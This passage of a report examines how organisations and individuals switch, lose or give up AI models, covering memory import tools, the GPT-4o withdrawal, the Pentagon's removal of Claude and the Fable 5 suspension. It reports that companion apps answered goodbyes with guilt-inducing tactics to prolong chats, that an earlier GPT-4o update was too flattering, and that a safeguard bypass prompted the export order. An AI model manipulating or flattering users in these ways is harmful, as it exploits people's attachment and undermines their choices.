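But Marro and Torr warn that an agent moving a company's data may match the wrong fields or leave out important information, which corrupts the data without an obvious failure. Many websites also forbid automated access in their terms of service, and some try to block it. Companies could even become dependent on the agent, especially if its maker has commercial reasons to favour certain suppliers.

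Checking that the replacement works may become the main expense of switching models. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking its work remains tied to human time. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots.

The AI scribe described earlier makes a dangerous error in one note out of 10,000. To be 95% confident that a replacement makes such errors no more often, a hospital would have to check about 30,000 of the new model's notes and find none. At two minutes per note, that would take 1,000 hours. An agent might convert the hospital's templates in an afternoon, but checking the notes would take just as long.

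The case for easy, automated replacement is strongest where software can test the result, as it often can with computer code. It is weaker for medical notes, legal advice and other work where mistakes are rare, serious and hard to spot. AI agents also do little about long contracts or staff habits. They can help move a company's stored information, but only if they have access to it.

### Open-weight models as a way out

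A company that uses an open-weight model can switch hosting providers and keep the same model. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten providers, while most closed models had only one. The company can keep its prompts, as well as any fine-tuned version it has its own copy of. It can also run the model on its own hardware, so the developer can't force it to switch models by retiring the one it uses.

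Changing hosts still requires some testing. Li and colleagues found that the same model could differ between hosts in speed, reliability and the amount of text it accepted. A model that accepts less text may not be able to handle a long contract. Hosts can also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which may change its answers even though its name stays the same.

Li and colleagues calculated that sending about 1.5 million requests for one Qwen model to suitable hosts would have cost 37.8% less than paying the official price. They did not test whether the answers were equally good, and their company sells this kind of service.

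Open-weight models also create a new dependence. A company can keep the version it has downloaded, but it relies on the developer to publish better ones. Nagle and Yue note that the most powerful open-weight models of 2025 came mainly from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An American company that moved to one of them to save money might have to switch again if its government or its customers ruled out Chinese models.

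The risks depend partly on where the model runs. Nagle and Yue found that companies often confuse sending confidential data to a host in China with running a Chinese model on their own servers. A company that runs the model itself can keep its data in-house, but it still has to consider whether the model contains hidden faults and whether an agent built on it could send data elsewhere.

An open-weight model is most useful as a fallback if the company has tested it in advance. A company that already knows which tasks the model can handle, and has prompts and hardware ready, can switch quickly if its main supplier raises prices or withdraws a model. Otherwise, it would have to do all that work under time pressure.

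## What keeps individual users with a particular chatbot?

A chatbot is easier to leave than a bank or a social network because rivals are free to try and a person who switches doesn't need friends to follow. Many people stay with one chatbot anyway, some because they like it and others because their subscription renews automatically, because the assistant has accumulated information about them, or because they have become attached to it. Researchers have measured inertia in other subscriptions and have studied attachment in some detail, but the claim that accumulated information keeps people from leaving still rests mostly on theory.

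### Using several at once

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% had used two or more in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab.

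That conclusion is too strong for the general public. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology communities on Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used a chatbot daily. The six-month window also inflates the figure, because someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude during that time counts as a user of both.

A larger survey that Awan and colleagues cite suggests less multi-homing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked nearly 2,000 US technology workers in early 2025 which assistants they used, and 82% used ChatGPT, 29% Gemini and 16% Claude. At most 45% can have used more than one of the three, because anyone who did must have used Gemini or Claude. The true share was probably lower, because the 45% counts people who used both Gemini and Claude twice. These figures leave out other assistants, and ChatGPT's rivals have gained users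 since.

People may use several assistants because each is good at something different, or because they are still looking for one they like. Among the 45 Claude users in the survey by Awan and colleagues, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude, which fits the second explanation. There was no clear link among users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

### What a chatbot remembers

An assistant's memory consists mostly of text. The company's software saves short notes about the user, or finds relevant passages in old chats, and adds them to the model's input before it answers, while the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* lists the kinds of detail that Claude keeps, including the user's job, current projects, communication preferences and the people in their life.

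Users may not know what they would lose by leaving, because they don't choose most of the notes a chatbot saves about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 1,058 ChatGPT conversations containing 22,971 exchanges. About 9% of the users' messages led ChatGPT to update its memory, and the system usually initiated the update, not the user.

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that an assistant becomes more valuable as it learns more about a person, until switching to another feels like losing part of one's own mind. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that users also become more dependent because the company can search the whole history of the relationship, while users forget most of it. Neither paper tests these ideas on users. *The Memory Wars* leaves it to future research to measure how much time and productivity people lose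 when they switch.

Many people may lose little by switching assistants. If a new assistant needs one extra minute of explanation in each of its first 60 conversations, the user spends an extra hour explaining. A novelist who has discussed two years of drafts with one assistant would lose much more.

### Taking the memory along

In 2026 AI companies began to help people import the memories that rival chatbots had stored about them. Anthropic opened its import tool to free users on March 2, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). Google launched an import tool for Gemini on March 26, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026).

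With both tools, the user copies a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists everything it has stored about them, and then pastes that list into the new one. Anthropic promises in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that this takes less than a minute. A lack of import functions held back portability on older online services, but it matters less here because a language model can read the list.

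The transfer can still lose information. The old chatbot writes the list, and the user has no easy way to check that it is complete. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the import as experimental and warns that Claude may not import everything. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may drop unrelated personal details. This matters most to people who use a chatbot for company or advice about their lives.

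Gemini can also import old conversations. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that users can download their chats from ChatGPT or Claude and upload them in files of up to 5 gigabytes. Google's *Make the switch* says that people can then search these conversations and continue them in Gemini. But as of April 2026, Google did not offer the import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, so EU residents could not use it to load the data they had a legal right to take with them.

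A chatbot's notes about a user may be less useful to a different model, even if the set is complete. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that copying memories directly from one AI agent to another could make the second perform worse. That research studied agents that carry out tasks, so personal chatbots may be less affected.

Some people will not want to move all their chats, for example because Google uses imported chats to train its models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, has built Selective Memory, a tool that flags conversations about subjects such as health and money so that users can remove them before a transfer. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) welcomes the tool but points out that users must install the programming language Python to run it. The article also warns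 that a downloaded chat archive could endanger someone at a checkpoint in a conflict zone.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a group that promotes portability, has designed a common format for chat histories, described in *AI & Data Portability*. But DTI worries in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that AI companies will lock users in through their data, as earlier online services did. For now, companies have a reason to make importing easy, because each wants its rivals' customers. A company that had already won most customers would have less reason to help people leave.

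Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the Gemini import in November. Without figures for completed imports, people outside the companies can't tell how many users these tools have helped to leave.

### Subscriptions that renew themselves

Replacing a payment card can reveal how many subscribers stay only because they do nothing. A subscription normally continues until the subscriber cancels it, but when the bank replaces the card, the seller may be unable to charge the old one, and the service then ends unless the subscriber acts.

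*Selling Subscriptions* (2023), by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, used payment card records to study ten popular services. Cancellations jumped when customers' cards were replaced. The paper estimates that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what they would have earned if customers had reconsidered their subscriptions every month.

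This is stronger evidence of inertia than a survey, because a card usually expires for reasons unrelated to the service. But the study was not about chatbots, and someone who opens ChatGPT every day is less likely to forget that they pay for it. The effect should be larger among people who subscribed for one project and now rarely use the product. Forgetting about a subscription can't explain why people stay with a free version.

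People also say they would leave more readily than such records suggest. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%:

| Response to a 25% price rise | Share of paying ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

If they all did as they said, the price rise would probably lose OpenAI money, because those who kept their plan would bring in only about 54% of the original revenue, plus whatever the people on cheaper plans still paid. But many who intended to leave would probably put it off, as British bank customers do.

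Inertia can also keep people paying for a chatbot they no longer use. If someone moves to Claude but forgets to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's revenue won't show that they have left, although the company could see that they had stopped using it. A strong enough reason to leave can overcome inertia. Anger at OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense, which Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions as one reason for moving, led to a wave of cancellations in 2026.

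### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model within days as an option for paying customers.

Those customers did not always get answers from the model they had chosen. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed a new safety measure in September. If a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT could switch to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected.

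On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Protest posts peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could mean several hundred thousand people. The share was higher among paying customers because free users could no longer select GPT-4o.

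People with some technical skill could still use GPT-4o through the API. But on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that followed updates in ChatGPT. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, so it was not quite the model people had been talking to.

The first protest succeeded and the second failed, possibly because most users had moved to newer models by 2026 and OpenAI had less to lose. That would fit Hirschman's view that complaints work best when customers might leave. OpenAI also had a safety reason to retire GPT-4o. In 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering, and it described GPT-5 as causing less unhealthy emotional reliance. Some protesters were therefore defending a model that OpenAI considered less safe in this respect, so pressure from users does not always favour the safer product.

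### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% showed practical dependence, for example because the user had built their work around GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, and 6% showed both. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

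People seem to have been angry about losing the choice as well as losing the model. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Lai treats this as suggestive because the first group was so small.

Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026, and used an AI model to classify them. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each could count towards two reasons:

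| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the conversation | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Shared history may have come last because ChatGPT users kept their accounts and old conversations when the model changed. Many still felt that they had lost someone. A tool that moves memories to a rival chatbot would not have helped them much, because they missed the way GPT-4o talked, which can't be exported in a file.

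Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai also found few people who described moving to another company. Lai attributes this to users seeing their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so going elsewhere made no sense to them and they could only protest.

The choice of hashtag is a simpler explanation. People who ask OpenAI to keep a model usually want to stay, while someone who had moved to Claude had little reason to post. The posts also came from few accounts, 381 in Lai's study and 6,270 in Wu's. They are good evidence of why some people cared so much about GPT-4o, but not of what share of ChatGPT's users felt the same way or how many left.

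### Companions that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI character as a friend or partner, and some respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about four in ten, the companion replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell them.

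The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults. The most effective produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Some tactics also made people more likely to say they would give up the app.

The experiments are strong evidence that a companion chatbot's reply can prolong a conversation, because the researchers controlled which reply people received. They do not show that such replies keep customers for months. A company that measures success by time spent could therefore favour replies that prolong conversations but eventually drive people away.

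### When a companion closes or changes

Users of companion apps can also be forced to leave. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed a companion service or changed it in a way that disrupted users' relationships with their chatbots. In 15 of them, safety or regulation was at least part of the reason. Character.AI, for example, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats after a teenager's suicide led to legal pressure. Companies gave adequate warning in only ten of the 30 cases, and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only eight.

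Do and colleagues used software to look for signs of distress in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the periods surrounding 19 of these events. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, although the second estimate is less certain. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, the share would have risen to about 2.2%.

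The odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more when a company offered no practical help than when it offered some. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 7% to 108%. Companies that provide help may also be more careful in other ways, which could account for part of the difference.

There is less evidence that warning people helps. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they knew beforehand that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were more attached to the AI. Among the real closures and changes, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but where it was poor, signs of depression became more common over the following days. The study covered only 19 events, so it could easily have missed a benefit from warnings.

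These results describe Reddit communities, not individual patients. The share of distressed posts may have risen because distressed users posted more after a change, even if nobody's health had worsened. Do and colleagues also selected most of the events partly because users had reacted badly, so a typical product update probably causes less distress.

Some people manage to take an AI companion with them to another service. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, users had about a week's notice. Jaime Banks questioned 58 of them, and many described the closure as a death. Many also tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Switching may seem more possible to people who see a companion as a character they can describe to a new model than to people who see it as part of one particular app.

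### Preference or lock-in?

Someone who stays with ChatGPT because it suits them best is not locked in. Distinguishing them from a user who is locked in would require knowing whether they would choose it again if a rival had the same information about them and switching took no effort. Emotional attachment is harder to classify. A person who enjoys a companion chatbot and wants to keep it has a preference, but one who would rather stop and can't bear the loss is closer to the students who wished that TikTok didn't exist.

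Satisfaction ratings can't settle why users stay with a particular chatbot. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. They attribute the gap to habit and first impressions. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, which would leave them out of the ratings. The group that started with another assistant also had only 39 people.

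The same survey suggests that many users would gain little by switching chatbots. Average ratings for Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were almost identical, at 3.80, 3.78 and 3.78. Even a little expense or inconvenience could therefore keep users with the one they already use.

A better test would copy the experiment that paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Researchers could pay ChatGPT users to try a rival and transfer the saved memories of a random half of them. The number who stayed with the rival would show how much of their loyalty to ChatGPT came from not knowing the alternatives. The difference between the two halves would measure how much saved memories keep people from switching.

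## What happened when organisations suddenly lost or had to remove an AI model?

In 2026 the US government twice made large numbers of people give up an AI model they used at work. The Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, which took about seven months, a month longer than planned. In June an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours. In a study of that shutdown, most of the programmers went back to Anthropic's previous model and kept working at about the same pace.

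### Why the Pentagon left Claude

Anthropic met the Pentagon's security requirements in late 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon had also signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic in July 2025, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

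The Pentagon wanted four AI companies, including Anthropic, to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that attack without human intervention, and by mid-February the Pentagon was considering dropping the company over these limits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

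On February 27, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) values the disputed contract at up to $200 million. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He allowed six months for the move to another provider and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal notice followed on March 5, so the six months ended in early September.

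Hegseth's decision to drop Claude forced the analysts, programmers and contractors who worked with it every day to give it up, though many of them didn't want to.

### What was built around the model

Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the classified networks, told Scientific American that taking one model out and installing another was simple. The magazine said the job takes minutes.

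The rest was harder. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that The Star published as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*. Two people said Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Staff also expected to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

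Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, described a simpler arrangement to Scientific American, in which Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent. Both accounts may be right about different parts of a very large organisation, and the chatbot uses would have been much easier to move.

Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

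She also worried about the people using the new model. Someone who has worked with Claude for months knows which of its answers to double-check. With a different model, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. The risk is greatest just after the change, and certifying the software doesn't reduce it.

### Seven months of moving

The Pentagon was slow to start replacing Anthropic's products after calling the company a threat to national security. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing those in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

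Elsewhere, people began doing some of Claude's work by hand. One official told Reuters that staff were searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel instead of Claude. Others delayed removing Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the removal, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

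That bet made some sense, because anyone who rebuilt a system around a rival model in March would have wasted the effort if the two sides had settled in May. Contractors faced the same dilemma and had to choose between committing to OpenAI, Google or xAI and leaving Anthropic in a way that would let them return quickly. Some people also thought Claude was better. One IT contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Reuters spoke to a small number of people, many of them anonymously, so it is hard to tell how common the resistance was.

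Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Yet the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Its portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, offered Google's Gemini. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that the other two models were not added until August 31. Some contractors had less time to remove Anthropic's products than the Pentagon gave itself. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to do so by September 1, according to TechNews (2026).

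On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven, he said, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him calling the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. He said the military would have been just as stuck if its only model had fallen behind the competition.

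The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) points out that nobody explained the delay.

Maven may not have moved as early as Michael said. Sources told the BBC they had seen Claude still in use in late September. Both accounts can be true only if that use was outside Maven, in the 10% of the work that had not yet moved. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the exit as smooth. His 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether he was counting systems, users or requests.

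Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Staff had told Reuters nearly the opposite in March, but the models had changed since. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of what losing Claude did.

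The courts did not stop the removal. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not punish Anthropic with a wider ban, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation in a separate case. In October, 17 former national security officials asked that court to rehear the case. They argued that its decision would threaten every defence contractor, according to Vincent.

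### Was it a realistic exit?

When the dispute began, the Pentagon had contracts with three rival suppliers, but none of their models was publicly known to be running on the classified networks. It took several months for the Pentagon to get a usable alternative.

The military kept its data and Maven itself, but its prompts and workflows needed rebuilding, and the agents that staff had made were at risk. People also had to learn how a new model behaved.

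The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month but finished much sooner than Saunders's figure of 12 to 18 months. The most likely reason is that Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, while much of the Pentagon's work was putting a different model into an existing one. Orders from senior officials probably also sped up approvals.

It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon could bear the loss, because it has not published figures on errors, delays or extra spending. But it kept using Claude in Iran until a replacement was ready, which suggests that its leaders thought a sudden loss would be too dangerous.

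### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had no such phase-out in June. On June 9, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same things, but said it would comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

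Anthropic's usual promise of 60 days' notice did not help customers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest one left. Customers could keep the same supplier, account and tools. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis of the research firm Gartner advised customers to choose a substitute themselves, based on how risky each task was, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback.

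Organisations that used Mythos lost more. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so no substitute could match it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the suspension would cut short tests companies were running to find weaknesses before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. Complaining to Anthropic would have been pointless because the company no longer controlled the decision.

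### What programmers did without it

The suspension gave researchers a rare chance to study people who lost a model for reasons unrelated to their work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available. They worked on public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared code. Anthropic's coding tool normally labels these proposals with the name of the model that helped write them.

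While Fable 5 was available, these programmers named it in 82.3% of their proposals. During the suspension, they named it in 0.9% and Opus 4.8 in 74.6%. The change took less than a day. Hua found no sign that they slowed down. They averaged 4.8 proposals a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

Hua also compared the share of proposals that became part of the project within a week with the share for 8,908 programmers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. For someone who makes five proposals a day, even the top of that range would mean about one more successful change every five days. Fable 5 had scored almost 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test, so customers might have expected to lose much more.

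This is good evidence that the programmers kept producing code, but weak evidence that the code was equally good. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, the authors themselves had accepted 95%, usually with no approval from anyone else. More than nine in ten proposals already succeeded before Fable 5 existed, so Opus 4.8 could have left more faults in the code without changing these figures much. The labels also identify only Anthropic's models, so they can't show how much work went to a rival's tool.

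### Did Anthropic lose customers?

Traffic on the OpenRouter gateway gives some idea of who moved to a rival. *Quantitative Analysis*, a commentary on the suspension, calculated each company's weekly share:

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released and suspended) | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
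| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that the Chinese company Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, four days after the suspension began. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and would have attracted users anyway, so these figures don't show how many came because Fable 5 was gone.

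The table also makes the change look larger than it was. Z.ai's share cannot have been zero in early June, because according to the same commentary, its older model handled about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the traffic. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June, 5.63 trillion tokens, was higher than the roughly 4.6 trillion it had before Fable 5 came out, but its share fell because the market grew faster. Some customers may have left, but most of Anthropic's business on OpenRouter had never depended on Fable 5.

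### The model that came back

On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while partners abroad had to wait. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud got it back a little later.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the conditions of the model's return. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the behaviour that prompted the order. It also promised to let the government test powerful new models before release, to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

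Customers got Fable 5 back with more restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could at first spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a few days they would have to pay extra for it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model had become worse, including at basic biology questions.

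In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the proposals by Hua's programmers named it. The programmers may have discovered that they didn't need it. But the new filter, the limits, the price, or a reluctance to depend again on a model that had disappeared could each also explain the low share.

On the four tests, Fable 5's customers did well despite having no notice. They had an acceptable model to switch to, could take almost everything with them, and moved within a day, and the measured loss was small. Mythos users had no equivalent model for the work they valued most.

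### Why one exit took months and the other a day

| | The Pentagon and Claude | Fable 5's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months | None |
| Time since the model became available | More than a year | Three days |
| Substitute on the first day | None publicly known on classified networks | Opus 4.8, from the same supplier |
| Approval of the substitute | Security review | Already in use |
| Time to move most of the work | Up to six months | Less than a day |

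Already using a substitute mattered more than having notice, since the customers with no notice had the easier exit. Six months helped the Pentagon mainly because it had to test, approve and install a replacement, which it could have done before the dispute. Michael's remark about relying on one model amounts to the same point.

The loss of Fable 5 is a weak test of dependence because nobody had time to become dependent on it. In three days, a company can try a model on a few tasks, but it can't train staff, build agents or write procedures around it. The prompts and tools customers had built for earlier Claude models also still worked. Losing a model after a year of use would be a harder test. So would losing all of a supplier's models at once, which would have forced Hua's programmers to move to another supplier and probably to new tools.

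Using two suppliers might not have been enough either. At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to the law firm Steptoe. A customer who wanted the newest American models could therefore find two companies' products unavailable for related reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries in this position, but warn that this hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume.

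The Pentagon is an unusual buyer. It had contracts with three other leading AI companies and could tell its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and start removing it. Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had a strong incentive to rebuild the software. But the Pentagon also faced obstacles that most customers don't, especially the classified networks.

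A hospital that had to change the model behind its AI scribe would not need the military's security reviews, but it would have its own checks, such as the privacy review that determined the pace in Alberta. If the hospital had bought its scribe, as Vanderbilt did, it would also have to wait for the vendor to offer another model, and few hospitals are important enough to a company like Microsoft to decide when that happens.

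## Can people and organisations go back to working without AI?

Going back to working without AI requires enough people who still know how to do the job without it, and a wide choice of rival models does not help with that. In the studies so far, experienced workers mostly coped with losing AI for a few days or weeks. The results for beginners conflict, though the better evidence suggests that they struggle more. Nobody seems to have measured what happens when an organisation gives up AI after relying on it for years.

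Even a customer with several AI suppliers may have to go back to working without AI at short notice. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

### What has to survive

Skill is the most obvious requirement for going back to working without AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as people making worse decisions without the algorithm than they would have made if they had never used it. By that standard, a doctor who writes notes more slowly without an AI scribe than with one has lost no skill if she is as fast as she would have been had she never used one.

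Going back to working without AI also requires enough skilled people. Vanderbilt would need to hire human scribes again, which would take far longer than a typical outage. Staff who joined after the AI arrived may never have seen anyone do the work without it, so they need written procedures. If the organisation has recorded its methods mainly as prompts for a model, they will have little to follow.

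Organisations need today's junior staff to become their future experts. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. A cut like the American one hardly affects a company's ability to go back to working without AI this year, because the experienced staff are still there, but it could matter a great deal once they retire.

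The workload must also be manageable without AI. Doctors at Vanderbilt thought an AI scribe saved them six minutes per visit. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day, at 24 minutes each, would need 30 minutes each without the scribe. She would have to see four fewer patients or work two hours longer. If the scribe saves only 20 minutes a day, the most that studies have measured, she would lose less than one appointment. Going back is therefore much easier for a hospital that let its doctors go home earlier than for one that filled the saved time with more patients.

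### Did Polish doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the AI was on or off.

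The study covered 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. It compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after:

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

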